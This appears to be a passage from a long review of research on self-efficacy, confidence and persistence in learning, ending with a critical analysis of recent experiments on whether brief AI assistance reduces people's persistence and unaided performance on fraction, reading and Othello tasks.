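| "You need to work hard" | 2.0, 6.4 | 47, 53 | 23, 24 | 50% |
| Visit without comment | 1.5, 5.1 | 49, 61 | 23, 25 | 58% |
| No visits | 1.2, 2.7 | 50, 53 | 26, 21 | 46% |

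The children who were told they had been working hard, perhaps a dozen times each, showed nearly three times the skill of any other group. They were the only group to gain significantly in self-efficacy, and they judged their own abilities most accurately (77 percent of their judgements matched their results, against about 50 percent in the other groups). Their persistence on hard problems also rose the most, but not by a statistically significant amount.

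Schunk explained the contrast between the two remarks by what the children had to believe to accept each one. A child who has just spent eight minutes on subtraction knows that she has been working, so the first remark fits her experience and explains her progress by something she can do again. The second remark is persuasion about the future, and she has no grounds to believe it until she has worked harder and seen that it helps. If the extra work doesn't help, she may decide that the adult doesn't understand how hard the task is.

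The result is awkward for Bandura's view that easy successes suggest high ability, since drawing a child's attention to her effort should then make her success less impressive. Schunk was aware of this and offered several possible explanations. Once they were thinking about effort, children may have noticed that the work was taking less of it. They may also have heard the remark as approval or as a sign that they were doing well, and "You need to work hard" as a sign that they weren't. The adults spoke matter-of-factly to avoid this, but Schunk could not rule it out. He also did not ask the children why they thought they had succeeded, so the experiment shows that the remark helped, but not that it helped by changing what the children credited for their success.

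The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. The children who had no visits could solve only 2.7 of 25 problems after two hours of lessons, while the children with no goals in the earlier experiment had made clear gains in the same time. Since two groups of ten did so differently with the same booklets, much of the gap between any two groups in a single experiment may come from which children happened to be in them. Schunk also analysed an experiment of this design and found that self-efficacy and progress through the lessons each helped to explain the children's final skill after he controlled for the other. This fits the theory, though it is still a correlation.

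Both experiments also dealt with one age group and one subject. The children were mostly middle-class and well behind in arithmetic, and their lessons lasted less than a week. Subtraction suits this kind of teaching unusually well, because an adult can explain each operation on a page, every problem has one right answer, and a child can see how many pages she has finished. Students writing an essay can't judge their progress by counting pages, since a longer essay may be worse. Schunk conceded in his 1991 review that much of the research on goals covers only short periods. He pointed to one longer study, by Morgan in 1985, in which near goals improved college students' grades and interest over an academic year, but Morgan did not measure self-efficacy.

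### Equal ability, different confidence

Children who learn more usually also become more confident, so it is hard to tell from experiments like these what confidence adds. Another approach is to compare children who are equally able and differ only in confidence. Janet Collins presented a paper on this in 1982, and her 1985 dissertation, *Self-Efficacy and Ability in Achievement Behavior*, describes such a comparison among 148 fifth-graders.

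Collins measured the children's mathematical ability and their self-efficacy for word problems. She divided them into three groups by ability and, within each group, compared the most confident third with the least confident third. Each third had roughly 16 children.

Ability explained only 6 percent of the differences in self-efficacy (a correlation of about .25), so some able children doubted themselves and some weak ones were confident. Within each level of ability, the confident children solved more problems at the first attempt. They also chose to retry a larger share of the problems they had got wrong, and did better on the second attempt. Choosing to retry is a good measure of persistence, and a better one than time spent, because a child can't score highly on it just by being slow. Deciding whether to retry is also when a student with a chatbot would be most tempted to ask for the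 answer.

The gap between confident and unconfident children was widest among those of average ability. Collins's abstract doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that confidence matters most when the outcome is in doubt. The weakest children would fail many problems however long they tried, and the strongest would solve many without having to persist.

Children with low self-efficacy tended to blame their failures on a lack of ability, while those with high self-efficacy tended to blame a lack of effort, which, unlike ability, they could change. This fits Schunk's finding that it helps to connect results with effort, although the children in his experiment were hearing about their successes. In Collins's study, how children explained their successes had no significant relation to their performance.

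Collins did not change anyone's confidence, which limits what her comparison can show. Children in the same ability third were not equally able, and the more confident ones may have been more able. Her ability test may also have missed things a child knows about herself, such as how well she reads word problems. Comparing only the top and bottom thirds makes the difference look larger than it would across a whole class. Confidence may have made the confident children keep trying, but years of good teaching or encouragement at home could have made them both more confident and more willing to try again.

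## The code-breaking game and the dispute over cause and effect

Collins could not show that confidence made the children persist, and much of the evidence for Bandura's theory has the same weakness. In 2001 Jeffrey Vancouver, a psychologist at Ohio University, began publishing experiments in which people did worse after they became more confident. Bandura rejected the results, and the two were still arguing about them a decade later.

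### How closely confidence and results go together

In 1991 Multon, Brown and Lent pooled 36 studies of students. On average, self-efficacy correlated .38 with academic performance and .34 with persistence. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation among students associated with self-efficacy, about 14 percent for performance and 12 percent for persistence.

Later research found a similar figure for performance. *Exploring the relationship between self-efficacy, social support, academic anxiety, and academic outcomes* (2025) pools 95 samples, with 49,072 students from primary school to university, and puts the correlation at .354. The correlation was higher for test scores and course grades (.526) than for teachers' ratings and students' reports of their own performance (.308). Individual studies vary widely. One found a correlation of only .09 between students' confidence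 in geography and their geography grades, while another found .47 between general self-efficacy and results. Bandura's preference for task-specific questions suggests that the geography correlation should be the higher one, though these are only two studies.

In a meta-analysis of research on college students, Robbins and colleagues (2004) found that academic self-efficacy correlated .496 with grade average and .359 with staying in college. They called staying in college "persistence", but it also depends on money, health and family, so it differs from continuing to work on a hard problem.

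Correlations like these would appear if confidence made students work harder and therefore do better, but they would also appear if confidence had no effect and students knew from past marks how good they were. A girl who has passed every mathematics test since she was eight has good reason to feel confident, and she would probably pass the next one even if she doubted herself.

The statistical model in the 2025 meta-analysis assumes that confident students feel better supported by the people around them, and that this support improves their results. Earlier researchers had assumed that support makes students confident. Most of the pooled studies measured everything at one time, so the data cannot show whether confidence or support came first.

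Researchers can try to separate confidence from ability by comparing students with the same past performance. Vancouver says in the web page *Response to Bandura* that the link between self-efficacy and later performance typically becomes negligible when they do this. Bandura objected that past performance is partly a product of past confidence, so the comparison removes some of the effect that researchers are looking for. Vancouver thought ability was the more likely explanation but accepted that Bandura could be right.

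His solution was to follow the same person over many attempts instead of comparing people with each other. In a guessing game, for example, Ada might usually feel confident and need about five guesses, while Ben doubts himself and needs about eight. Comparing them suggests that confidence helps. But if Ada needs six guesses in the games she starts out most confident and only five in the others, her confidence may be hurting her. Her ability hardly changes from one game to the next, so it can't explain the difference.

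### Cracking the code

Vancouver used the game Mastermind, in which a player works out a hidden pattern of colours. After each guess, the computer shows how close it was, and the player uses this feedback to choose the next guess. Each new game has a new pattern, but the method of finding it stays the same. In the first study, reported in *The changing signs in the relationships among self-efficacy, personal goals, and performance* (Vancouver, Thompson and Williams, 2001), players needed 6.4 tries on average.

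In the Mastermind studies, the researchers found the usual positive correlation between players' average self-efficacy and their average performance (.54). But when they followed each player from game to game, they found that a good game raised the player's self-efficacy, and that higher self-efficacy tended to come before a worse game.

Luck alone could produce this result. Someone who solves a game quickly through a lucky guess will feel more confident, and will probably do worse next time without that luck. Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues (2002), in *Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance*, therefore changed people's confidence deliberately. In the first study, they raised it for 43 of 87 undergraduates by having the computer tell them that they had found the pattern on their third try, which was impressive but believable. On the next game, these students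 did worse than the others.

To find the reason, the researchers ran a second study with 104 undergraduates and counted logical errors, meaning guesses that the feedback had already ruled out. For example, if a player learns that none of the colours in a guess are in the code, using any of them again is a logical error. More confident players were more likely to make these errors. Vancouver concluded that they thought less carefully about the feedback because they believed they had already considered it enough.

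These experiments measured belief and performance but not persistence, and the logical errors are indirect evidence about effort. The rigged game is still the best evidence that confidence itself can do harm, because the players whose confidence was raised were chosen at random.

### Why a confident student may study less

Vancouver based his prediction on control theory, which the psychologist William Powers had applied to human behaviour. According to this theory, people act to close the gap between where they want to be and where they think they are, and they ease off as the gap closes. Confidence makes the gap look smaller or easier to close.

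Suppose a student needs 80 points on an exam and is starting from zero. If she expects to gain 10 points for each hour of study, she will plan to study for 8 hours. If her self-efficacy is higher and she expects 20 points an hour, she will plan to study for only 4 hours, half as long.

Whether this hurts her depends on whether her estimate is right. If she does gain 20 points an hour, she reaches 80 points and has four hours left for something else. If she gains only 10, she goes into the exam with 40. Her score is 80 times her actual rate divided by the rate she expected, so a student who expects 15 points an hour and gains 10 ends up with about 53, two-thirds of what she needs. On this account, confidence does damage only when it is poorly calibrated to ability.

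Doubt can also stop a student from starting. If she expects to gain one point an hour, she would need 80 hours, and she may well decide not to study at all. Vancouver, More and Yoder tested this part of the argument in 2008. People used a mouse to click on squares that moved around a screen. The researchers told them how big the next square would be and let them choose how long to spend on it, from nothing to ten seconds. People were more likely to skip the small squares, which they were less sure of hitting. But when they did attempt a small square, they gave it more time than a large one.

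High self-efficacy therefore affected two parts of persistence in opposite ways. It made people more willing to attempt a square but reduced the time they spent on it once they tried. Researchers who count skipped problems could find that confidence increases persistence, while those who time people on the problems they attempt could find the reverse.

### Preparing for an exam

Vancouver and Kendall (2006), in *When self-efficacy negatively relates to motivation and performance in a learning context*, studied the question outside the laboratory. They followed students through a course and, generally two days before each exam, asked them what grade they would get if they took it immediately. This wording matters because a student predicting her actual grade would allow for the studying she still plans to do, so her answer would be a poor measure of what she thinks she can do now. The researchers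 also asked students how long they intended to study, and afterwards how long they had studied.

Students planned to study less when they felt better prepared than usual, and that result held up in a later reanalysis. The evidence that they then did worse on the exam is much weaker. The original analysis gave a p-value of .046, just under the conventional .05 limit for statistical significance. When Bandura had a colleague repeat it with newer software, the result was no longer significant. Vancouver repeated it too and got .051. He pointed out that the estimated size of the effect had not changed. He had looked at exam results only because a reviewer asked, and he said he had not expected to find an effect.

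The students also reported their own study time and may have misremembered it. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that confidence reduces planned effort, but poor evidence that it lowers grades.

The researchers had also tried Bandura's usual method of asking students how sure they were of reaching each of several grades. Some students gave a low rating to a low grade because they were sure of getting a higher one. They had rated whether they would get exactly that grade, when the question was whether they could get at least that grade. The researchers dropped those ratings. The same misunderstanding could affect other measures of students' confidence about course grades.

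### Bandura's reply

Bandura replied with Edwin Locke, a psychologist known for his research on goals. In *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003), they argued that nine meta-analyses and a large body of research on goals contradicted Vancouver's findings. They also thought that control theory left out half of motivation. People close gaps between themselves and their goals, but they also create new gaps by setting harder goals. A student who feels sure of 80 points may decide to aim for 95 and study longer.

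Vancouver himself found evidence for that effect in the second of his 2001 studies, in which he gave some players harder goals than others. Players with higher self-efficacy were more willing to accept a difficult goal, and difficult goals improved performance. Confidence can therefore help people by leading them to accept harder goals, but it can also harm them by making them complacent once the goal is fixed. The student in the example studies less because her target stays at 80.

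The nine meta-analyses are less decisive than they seem. Where they compare confident people with less confident people, they can't contradict a result about the same person at different times, just as Ada's advantage over Ben doesn't show which of her own games went best. Experiments that change people's beliefs, such as Weinberg's on physical strength, are a better answer to that result. But Weinberg's participants were competing in a test of endurance, where the effort comes during the performance, while Vancouver's students were deciding how much to prepare.

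Bandura and Locke also criticised Mastermind as a game of chance. Vancouver accepted that it involved some luck, and he had dropped any game solved on the first guess. But players differed consistently in how well they did, which would not happen if the game were all luck. In 2012 Bandura added that the games were disconnected, so players could not build on what they had learned. This is a fairer objection to applying the results to school, where each lesson depends on the last. Vancouver replied that self-efficacy is supposed to matter even when people aren't learning anything new, and that experiments should settle whether the result carries over.

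The two sides disagreed less than the tone of their argument suggests. Bandura had written that people who feel supremely capable see little need to study, which is almost exactly what Vancouver and Kendall found. Vancouver always expected the harmful effect on performance to be weak. They differed mainly over how often this effect occurs.

### Following people over time

Other researchers have since measured confidence and performance repeatedly to see which better predicts later changes in the other. In *Revisiting the Within-Person Self-Efficacy and Performance Relation*, students who did well in class exams became more confident, as did people who did well at a computerised learning task. Neither group did better after becoming more confident.

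Sitzmann and Yeo (2013), in *A Meta‐Analytic Investigation of the Within‐Person Self‐Efficacy Domain*, pooled studies of this kind. When people were more confident than usual, they tended to do somewhat better afterwards, with a correlation of .23. But practice usually makes people both better and more confident, so the two can correlate even if neither affects the other. After the researchers removed this steady upward trend, the correlation fell to .06, which was not statistically significant. The correlation between past performance and later confidence was .40, and removing the trend reduced it only to .30. They concluded that self-efficacy is mainly a product of past performance.

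Removing the trend could also hide a real effect if growing confidence is part of why people steadily improve. And an average near zero may combine situations where confidence helps with others where it does nothing. Sitzmann and Yeo's estimates of the effect of confidence ranged from −.02 to .33, depending on the task and the method.

Kate Talsma and colleagues asked the same question about schoolwork in 2018. They pooled 11 studies, with 2,688 students, that had measured both academic self-efficacy and performance at two times. Among students who were equally confident at first, those who performed one standard deviation better were .205 standard deviations more confident at the second measurement. Among students who performed equally well at first, those who were one standard deviation more confident performed .071 standard deviations better at the second. Confidence therefore affected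 later performance about a third as much as performance affected later confidence. Among children, performance affected later confidence, but confidence did not affect later performance.

Talsma, Norris and Schuez (2019), in *Self-efficacy and academic performance*, noted that the earlier studies had always asked about confidence before testing performance. The answer changed in studies that tested first and asked afterwards, where confidence affected performance more than performance affected confidence. Timing may be part of the explanation. When the test comes first, the confidence rating is the researchers' most recent measurement before the next test. Students also rate themselves with a fresh result in mind, so their judgement is likely to be better informed.

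The largest recent study of how these effects unfold over time looked at academic self-concept, a broader idea than self-efficacy that covers how competent students feel in a subject. *I Feel Competent, Therefore I Am* (Núñez-Regueiro, Marsh and colleagues, 2026) used data on more than 9,000 students at French vocational schools who were tested and surveyed three times over two school years. It separated each student's usual level from their ups and downs, because older methods can mistake stable differences between students for an effect of skill on self-concept or the reverse. In mathematics, skill changed self-concept within the same semester, while self-concept predicted skill about eight months later. Results for French were similar.

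| Analysis | Belief to later performance | Performance to belief |
|---|---|---|
| Sitzmann and Yeo, trend included | .23 | .40 |
| Sitzmann and Yeo, trend removed | .06 | .30 |
| Talsma's 2018 analysis | .07 | .21 |
| Núñez-Regueiro and colleagues, mathematics self-concept | .11 to .16 | .16 to .22 |

The figures in the first two rows are correlations and the others are standardised regression coefficients, so small differences between the rows mean little. In the French study, 55 percent of the self-concept scores and 49 percent of the skill scores were missing by the third round, although the results held when the researchers left out students with missing later data. In every row, performance still affects belief more than belief affects performance.

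The French result suggests why short experiments may find no benefit from confidence. A good mark can make a student feel more competent within weeks, but that feeling has to change how much she takes part and practises before it can improve her skill, which may take most of a school year.

### When more confidence means more effort

Beck and Schmidt (2015), in *Negative Relationships Between Self-Efficacy and Performance Can Be Adaptive*, showed that the effect of confidence on effort can reverse within a single task. Seventy undergraduates completed 42 school mathematics problems in six blocks and rated their self-efficacy before each block. The researchers randomly assigned some to a limit of seven minutes per block and gave the rest unlimited time.

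Under the time limit, students spent about 5 seconds less on each problem for every ten points their confidence rose above its usual level on a 100-point scale. Without a limit, they spent about 12 seconds more for the same rise. Confident students who were short of time saved it for later problems, while those with plenty of time seem to have thought the extra work worthwhile.

Working faster helped some students and hurt others. Beck and Schmidt calculated that, under the time limit, a student whose confidence rose from low to moderate would cut her time per problem from about 56 seconds to 43 and raise her score from 59 to 64 percent, because she would no longer get stuck on single problems. If her confidence then rose to high, her time would drop to 29 seconds and her score would fall back to 59 percent. Each step is a 25-point rise in confidence, about three times the typical variation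 from block to block, so most real changes would have had much smaller effects.

The effect of confidence also depends on how clear the feedback is. Schmidt and DeShon reported in 2010 that people solving anagrams did worse after becoming more confident if they could not easily tell how well they were doing, and better if they could. In the exam example, a student who takes a practice test after four hours and scores 40 will see that she was wrong about her rate, and can keep studying. Without that feedback, she can judge her progress only by her confidence.

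The harmful effect also appears when researchers compare groups of people instead of following one person over time. Vancouver, Gullekson and colleagues raised or lowered people's self-efficacy and found that those with higher self-efficacy took on more tasks but were less motivated and performed worse on each one. That might suit an employer who wanted many adequate reports, but not a teacher who wanted one good essay.

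Some researchers have suggested that a little doubt is best for learning. *Overconfidence in Self-Efficacy*, a page by the American learning research centre LearnLab, describes work by Stone in which mildly underconfident people seemed more motivated than overconfident people or those with serious doubts. Stone treated spending longer on a task as a sign of greater effort, but as with Walsh's analogies, people may also take longer because they are stuck.

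### Claims about AI and confidence

The claim that AI harms learning by lowering students' confidence has two parts. AI must lower students' belief in what they can do without it, and that lower belief must make them learn less. Evidence for the first part does not establish the second. If students who use chatbots heavily are both less confident and worse at the work, their poor skill may have caused their low confidence, and perhaps their chatbot use as well.

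The estimates above also suggest that confidence has a modest effect on later performance. Suppose a semester with a chatbot lowers students' self-efficacy by half a standard deviation. Using the table's regression coefficients of .07 to .16, their later scores would be .035 to .08 standard deviations lower, or about 0.5 to 1.2 marks on a test with a standard deviation of 15 marks. This is a rough estimate, because the coefficients describe ordinary changes in belief and the higher one is for self-concept. Small losses could also add up over several years. But if an experiment finds that students do much worse on an unaided test soon after using AI, lost confidence is unlikely to be the main reason, and a lack of practice is a more obvious explanation.

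The opposite claim, that AI helps students by making them more confident, faces the same problem and also carries the risk of overconfidence. Later studies show that people tend to overrate their own performance after using AI. A student who becomes more confident without becoming more able may stop studying sooner. A fall in confidence can also help, if a student finds out that she can't solve the problems alone and studies harder as a result. A survey would show that her confidence fell, but she might do better on the exam.

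To show that confidence is what links AI use to learning, researchers would have to change students' confidence, as Vancouver did by rigging the game, while keeping the AI help the same. They would also need to measure confidence at the right time, because a rating that students give after practising with a chatbot but before any test without it rests on little evidence about what they can do alone.

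In the exam example, a student using a chatbot can easily overestimate how fast she is learning. She may get through 20 points' worth of problems an hour but gain only 10 points' worth of skill. If she plans by the faster rate, she will stop after four hours with half the skill she needs. A short test without the chatbot after two hours would show that she had gained 20 points, not the 40 she expected, while she still had time to change her plan.

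## Ten minutes with an AI assistant and the willingness to keep trying

The most direct evidence that AI help can make people give up sooner comes from three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for about ten minutes, then took it away and gave them three more problems. The other participants worked without AI throughout. In all three experiments, people who had used the assistant solved fewer of the last three problems. They also skipped more, though in the largest experiment this difference was small enough to be due to chance.

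Skipping measures persistence, and solving measures unaided performance. The researchers did not measure self-efficacy. The main text and appendices mention no questions about confidence, although the researchers cite a chapter by Maddux on self-efficacy when explaining why persistence matters.

### Fractions with an assistant, then without

Two of the experiments used fractions, partly because people get better at them with practice. In the first, 354 Americans from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, received 15 problems. The first 12 grew harder, from one operation, such as 5/6 − 1/3, to three.

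The researchers randomly assigned 191 people to have access to OpenAI's GPT-5 in a panel beside the problems and 163 to work alone. They gave the model each problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and get a correct answer at once. In both groups, anyone who entered a wrong answer saw the correct solution.

The assistant became unavailable after the twelfth problem. The instructions had said this would happen for some problems, but not which ones. This sudden removal was the opposite of the gradual withdrawal that Bandura recommended.

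Everyone then did the same three problems without help. One of them, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared during practice, so someone who had worked it out a few minutes earlier had an advantage over someone who had copied the answer from GPT-5.

### What the skip button measures

Participants could skip any problem by pressing a button. Their pay was fixed ($2.60 for about 13 minutes in the first experiment), and the instructions said there was no penalty for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that skipping is a deliberate decision not to engage and measures persistence independently of ability.

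Like the choice to retry a problem in Collins's study, skipping is a clearer measure of persistence than time spent, but it depends on ability. Someone who can't multiply fractions has more reason to skip a multiplication problem than someone who can. In the second fractions experiment, people working alone skipped about 1 percent of the three easy opening problems and 7 percent of the harder ones at the end.

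The skip rate also doesn't measure how long people tried. Someone who struggles for five minutes and then skips counts as giving up, while someone who types a random fraction after three seconds does not. The skip rate measures only willingness to attempt a problem. In Vancouver's experiment with moving squares, that willingness rose as time spent fell.

Pay was also fixed, so a participant who skipped all three problems finished sooner for the same money and lacked the incentive that Bandura's theory assumes. The experiments therefore measure how willing people are to do fractions when nothing depends on the result, which is a reasonable model of optional homework but a poor one of an exam.

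### The results and the uneven exclusions

| Experiment | People analysed (AI, no AI) | Solved without help (AI, no AI) | Skipped (AI, no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 185, 122 | 57%, 73% | 20%, 11% |
| Fractions, second | 308, 277 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% |
| Reading | 85, 83 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant skipped 20 percent of the problems, compared with 11 percent in the comparison group. That is 0.6 versus 0.33 skipped problems per person, or about one extra skipped problem for every four people who had used the assistant. The effect size was 0.25 for skipping and 0.42 for solving.

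Both figures are probably too large, because the researchers excluded people in a way that favoured the group without AI. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to make sure everyone left could do basic fractions. But a person who can't do fractions could still get three right by asking GPT-5, so the AI group kept nearly all its weakest members. The exclusions removed only 6 of the 191 people who had the assistant, compared with 41 of the 163 who worked alone.

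A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If chance put equal shares of weak participants in both groups, about 42 of them were still in the AI group for the final problems. If those 42 solved none of the three problems, the other 143 solved about 74 percent, as many as the people who had worked alone. If the 42 solved a fifth, the gap between the other 143 and the people who had worked alone was 5 points, compared with 16 for the whole AI group. If the 42 skipped half of the problems, the other 143 skipped about as often as the people who had worked alone.

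Liu and colleagues point out this flaw and designed the second experiment to remove it. All 667 new recruits began with three one-step problems and no help. The researchers then dropped only those who failed the attention check or solved none of the three, which removed 41 people from each group. So that both groups would lose something, they also gave the people working alone a panel with the worked solutions to the opening problems, which everyone had already seen. The panel disappeared at the same time as the assistant.

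With these changes, the gap in problems solved fell from 16 points to 6 but was still statistically significant, with an effect size of 0.19. The gap in skipping fell from 9 points to 3 and was not significant. Its confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 0.26, so the data are compatible with no effect on skipping and with one as large as in the first experiment.

The difference in skipping explains at most half of the difference in solving. Skipped problems counted as wrong, and the skip rates differed by 3 points while the solve rates differed by 6. On the problems they attempted, people who had used the assistant got about 79 percent right and the others 83 percent.

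The two groups in the second experiment also received different instructions. The people working alone read that the researchers "highly encourage" them to use pen and paper and take their time. Those with the assistant read that they should feel free to ask it for hints, answers or solutions. Some of the extra effort in the group without AI may have come from the researchers' encouragement.

### Reading questions

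The third experiment used reading questions from free practice materials for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each question gave two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether video game tournaments are sport, and asked how the writer of one would respond to the other. The 201 participants did one question alone, then five with or without GPT-5, then three unaided. Those without AI had a panel of test-taking tips, which was also removed for the last three questions. Liu and colleagues counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts that fast.

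Both differences were significant, with effect sizes of 0.42. However, the result for skipping rests on very few people. The 85 people who had used the assistant skipped about 20 questions in total (8 percent), and the other 83 skipped two or three (1 percent). When the researchers removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group to make the groups equal in size, that group's skip rate fell to 6 percent, which was still significantly higher than the other group's.

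Missed practice is a weaker explanation for the 13-point gap in reading than for a gap in fractions, because five questions can hardly teach an adult to read better. The group without AI did gain some familiarity with the type of question, though, since every question asked how one author would respond to another.

### People who asked for answers

At the end of the second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had mainly used the assistant. Most said they had used it to get answers directly.

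| Main use of the assistant | People | Solved at the end | Change from the opening problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 189 (61%) | 65% | −10 points |
| Hints or clarifications | 82 (27%) | 76% | +5 points |
| None | 37 (12%) | 89% | +11 points |
| Worked without AI (comparison group) | 277 | 77% | +1 point |

People who had asked for answers skipped 13 percent of the final problems, compared with 5 percent for those who had asked for hints and 7 percent for the group without AI. Those who asked for hints therefore did about as well as the group without AI.

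These figures do not show that asking for answers caused the harm, because participants chose how to use the assistant. The groups had done about equally well on the opening problems, but three one-step sums are only a rough test. The 37 people who ignored the assistant practised alone, much like the comparison group, yet their solve rate on the final problems was 12 percentage points higher, which suggests that the test missed something. They were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with.

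The randomized comparison limits how much of the gap can be due to asking for answers. Access to the assistant lowered the AI group's average by 6 points. If the whole drop came from the 61 percent who asked for answers, they lost about 10 points on average. They were 12 points behind the comparison group, so about 2 points of the gap would reflect differences that existed before they used the assistant. If people who asked for hints also lost something, the effect of asking for answers was even smaller.

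Liu and colleagues also emphasise that the people who asked for answers scored 10 points lower on the final problems than on the opening ones. This fall does not show that anyone became worse at fractions, because the opening problems had one step each, while two of the final three had more. The comparison group stayed level on the harder problems, presumably because its members had practised.

### Why people gave up sooner

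Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall in persistence. One is that people who see a chatbot finish a task in seconds may come to expect that speed, so working alone feels like more effort than before. Each use would strengthen that expectation and make the next more tempting.

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with 592 people. Some participants first did two short tasks with a chatbot, some did them alone, and others did none. Everyone then received easy tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, and could choose to use the chatbot. Those who had just used it chose it for 44.5 percent of these tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for those who had worked alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, even though people who used the chatbot in this part of the study took about seven seconds longer.

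But their beliefs about effort did not change. So using AI for a few minutes can change how long people think work takes, but there was no sign in this experiment that it makes unaided work seem harder. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that people may have just carried on with whatever they had been doing. The researchers also measured whether people chose to use a chatbot, and someone without that choice may behave differently.

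Liu and colleagues' other explanation is that people learn what they can do by working through difficulty, so those who never do so misjudge their abilities and give up too early. This is close to Bandura's argument about mastery experience. But people can also overrate themselves, and someone who does so after using AI should be more willing to start a problem. The explanation works only if people who have used AI underrate themselves, which the experiments did not test.

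People who use AI may also end up with lower self-efficacy than people who work alone, even if AI does not make them doubt themselves. A person who solves 11 fraction problems alone has 11 chances to learn that she can do it, so her self-efficacy may rise while the self-efficacy of a person who copied the answers stays the same. Walsh's students also grew more confident as they practised.

The size of the effects doesn't settle whether a difference in self-efficacy caused them. Even if all of Multon's .34 correlation between self-efficacy and persistence were causal, the two groups would have to differ in self-efficacy by about 0.75 standard deviations to produce the difference in skipping in the first fractions experiment, and by about 0.3 to produce the difference in the second. A gap of 0.3 is plausible after ten minutes in which only one group practised, but nobody measured it.

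### Lost practice and lost tools

Practice can also produce the difference without any change in belief. People who had just solved 11 fraction problems remembered how to find a common denominator, so the last three were easier for them. People who had typed "answer?" were rustier, and it is sensible to skip a problem you find harder when nothing depends on solving it.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that fits this account. In the study, 124 people put six objects in order using a set of clues. For 20 minutes, some could ask a simulated AI to reveal where one of the objects went, for a small or larger deduction of points. Once the help was removed, all groups placed objects equally accurately, but those who had been offered help for the small deduction took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who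 had never had help.

In that experiment, the people who had had cheap help earned money for each correct puzzle, and they were slower but did no worse. Liu's participants earned nothing extra for a correct answer, and some skipped questions. Perhaps lost practice makes unaided work slower, and people accept this when they are paid for results but skip questions when they are not. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

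Wu, Belem and colleagues also estimated how much each person's ability had changed. The gains were larger among people who spent more of their time thinking before they asked for help. Once the researchers accounted for thinking time, the number of requests made no difference. The link between thinking time and gains is a correlation, because people chose how long to think.

Annoyance or boredom at losing a useful tool could also make people skip. A separate team, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), ran four experiments with 3,562 people for *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human’s intrinsic motivation*. People who moved from working with AI to working alone became more bored and less motivated by the work itself. Fortune (2025) reported a 20 percent rise in boredom and an 11 percent fall in motivation, on tasks such as drafting emails and writing performance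 reviews. The participants also felt more in control once they worked alone. So people can lose interest in a task after using AI without feeling less capable, although feeling in control is not the same as self-efficacy.

The flyingpenguin blog post *Skinner's AI* goes further and interprets the whole result of Liu's experiments as withdrawal. It argues that people had learned to expect a reward every time they asked, and when the rewards stopped they behaved as conditioned subjects do. The post calls the assistant an "answer-vending machine". Ordinary chatbots do not come with the answer key to a user's homework, but they answer most fraction problems correctly, so the experiment is a better model of homework than the post suggests. The post also says that participants had no warning, but the instructions told them that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems.

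If withdrawal is the explanation, persistence should recover within minutes or hours. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the assistant and say they do not know how long the effect lasts. The people working alone also had panels disappear, which controls for the change in the screen, but losing a list of solutions they had already seen is a much smaller loss than losing an assistant that does the work.

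Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that a drop in performance after a tool is removed may reflect only the missing tool and not a change in the person. This applies to the fall within the AI group, since people who had been getting answers from GPT-5 will solve fewer problems without it. It does not apply to the comparison between the two groups, because neither had help at the end. They also warn that a comparison group is practising, which does apply here, so a gap between the groups may mean that the comparison group improved while the AI group did not.

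The researchers could distinguish between these explanations by adding a third group that spent the ten minutes on an unrelated task, such as sorting pictures, and then did the same three fraction problems. If this group skipped as often as the people who had used the assistant, then the assistant's users had only missed out on practice. If this group skipped less, something about using the assistant, or losing it, made people give up. Before the final problems, the researchers could also use Bandura and Schunk's method to ask everyone how sure they were of solving them alone, which would show whether self-efficacy had already changed.

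### A contrary result from Othello

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found no loss of unaided performance after AI help. Participants played the closing stages of Othello, a board game in which players capture an opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. In the first game, 111 people could talk to GPT-5.5, which had access to the best next move and coached players but would give the answer if asked. Another 100 played without AI. Everyone then played two more games alone.

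In the first game, people with the assistant finished with 27.3 of the 64 discs on average, compared with 21.5 for those without. In the unaided games, the group that had used the assistant finished with a quarter of a disc more, a difference well within what chance could produce. The study measured how well people played, so it provides no evidence about persistence.

Several differences could explain why the results conflict with Liu's. The comparison group in the Othello study had played only one game before the unaided ones, so it had practiced much less than people who had solved 11 or 12 fraction problems. Players also had to send the assistant at least five messages. They asked for a solution in only 28 percent of the messages and explained their own thinking in 31 percent. By contrast, most people who had an assistant in the second fractions experiment said they had used it mainly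 to get answers.

Players who asked the assistant for solutions more often did better in the assisted game but worse when they played alone afterwards (a correlation of −.22 with their unaided scores). Those who explained their thinking more often did better alone (.36), and those who did this in at least 40 percent of their messages finished the unaided games with 1.8 more discs than the group without AI. As with the fractions, players chose how to use the assistant, so those who explained their thinking may simply have been more interested in the game. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for skill measured before the assistant was available, but those measures were brief.

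After the unaided games, the people who had used the assistant rated their success higher than the others did (2.95 against 2.51), although they had played no better. They were judging games they had already finished, so the ratings don't measure self-efficacy. But we would expect lower ratings if a short session with AI made people doubt themselves.

### Longer than ten minutes

Other experiments have tested performance after AI help more often than persistence. In a randomized trial by the AI company Anthropic, software developers learned a new Python library (a collection of ready-made code), and those who had AI help did worse on a quiz about it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a review of research on what people can do after AI assistance, also describes a study by Karny and colleagues in which people made a series of decisions with AI help and afterwards showed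 neither a loss of skill nor any learning.

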